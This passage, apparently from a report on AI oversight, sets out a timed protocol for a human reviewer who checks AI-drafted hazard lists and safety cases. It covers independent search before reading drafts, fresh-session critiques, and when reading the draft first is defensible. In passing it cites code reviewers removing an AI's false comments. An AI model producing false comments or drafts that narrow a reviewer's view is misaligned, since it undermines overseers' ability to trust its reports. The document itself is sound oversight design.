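| 45 | Writes down the necessary assumptions and the test results that would delay release, then saves a copy | Untested | Advice from the DeepMind review |
| 90 | Reads the three drafts and marks every difference from these notes | Inferred | Code reviewers removed many of an AI's false comments |
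| 45 | Inspects records that the drafter did not choose | Untested | Gaps in Anthropic's logs and searches |
| 45 | Puts the drafts away and searches again | Inferred | In memory experiments, people recalled more words once the cues were gone |
| 30 | Asks a fresh AI session to criticise the drafts, without showing it the reviewer's notes | Tested | People found more planted flaws in summaries with AI critiques |
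| 45 | Merges the lists and gives a reason for each hazard removed | Untested | Merging can delete unusual entries |
| 30 | Writes the verdict, the remaining doubts and what would change the verdict | Untested | Advice from the DeepMind review |

The reviewer works for three and a quarter hours before opening the drafts. Some of that time will go on hazards the AI has already described well. If the drafts are very long, the organisation should add hours or a second reviewer, because taking time from the early steps would remove the main protection against the drafts narrowing the hazards the reviewer finds.

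If there are two reviewers, each should complete the first four steps alone. They can then divide the drafts and check each other's work, as two members of the DeepMind review team did with the two branches of the argument.

The criticism from the fresh AI session comes more than an hour before the end so that the reviewer can act on it. An hour is enough to add a hazard or request another test, but not to run the test, so the reviewer needs to be able to answer "not yet". Barrett's team noted that, with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

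### When to read the draft first

If the overseer has only an hour, reading the draft is probably the best use of it. Suppose a person without a draft would find 85% of the hazards in eight hours, finding the same fraction of the remaining hazards each hour. That person would find about 21% in the first hour. A draft with 65% of the hazards, the coverage that Siddique assumed, contains about three times as many. Even severe narrowing would lower the total by only a few percentage points, because the person has time to add so little.

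Reading the draft first also makes sense when the AI's coverage is very high, at about 90% or more by Siddique's formulas. It is hard to know when a draft is that good, but an organisation could keep the AI's drafts for earlier systems and check how many of the hazards discovered later were in them. This would be a better guide than how complete a new draft looks, though it would miss hazards that have not yet caused trouble.

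Reading the draft first is easiest to justify for a small update to a familiar system, where people have already analysed the original and a mistake would be easy to reverse. It is harder to justify for a new kind of agent with access to sensitive systems, because the earlier record is a poor guide to the new hazards and the 10% that a good draft omits could include the worst one. If the overseer has only an hour to review such a system, they can read the draft and report what it contains, but should not certify that the list of hazards is complete.
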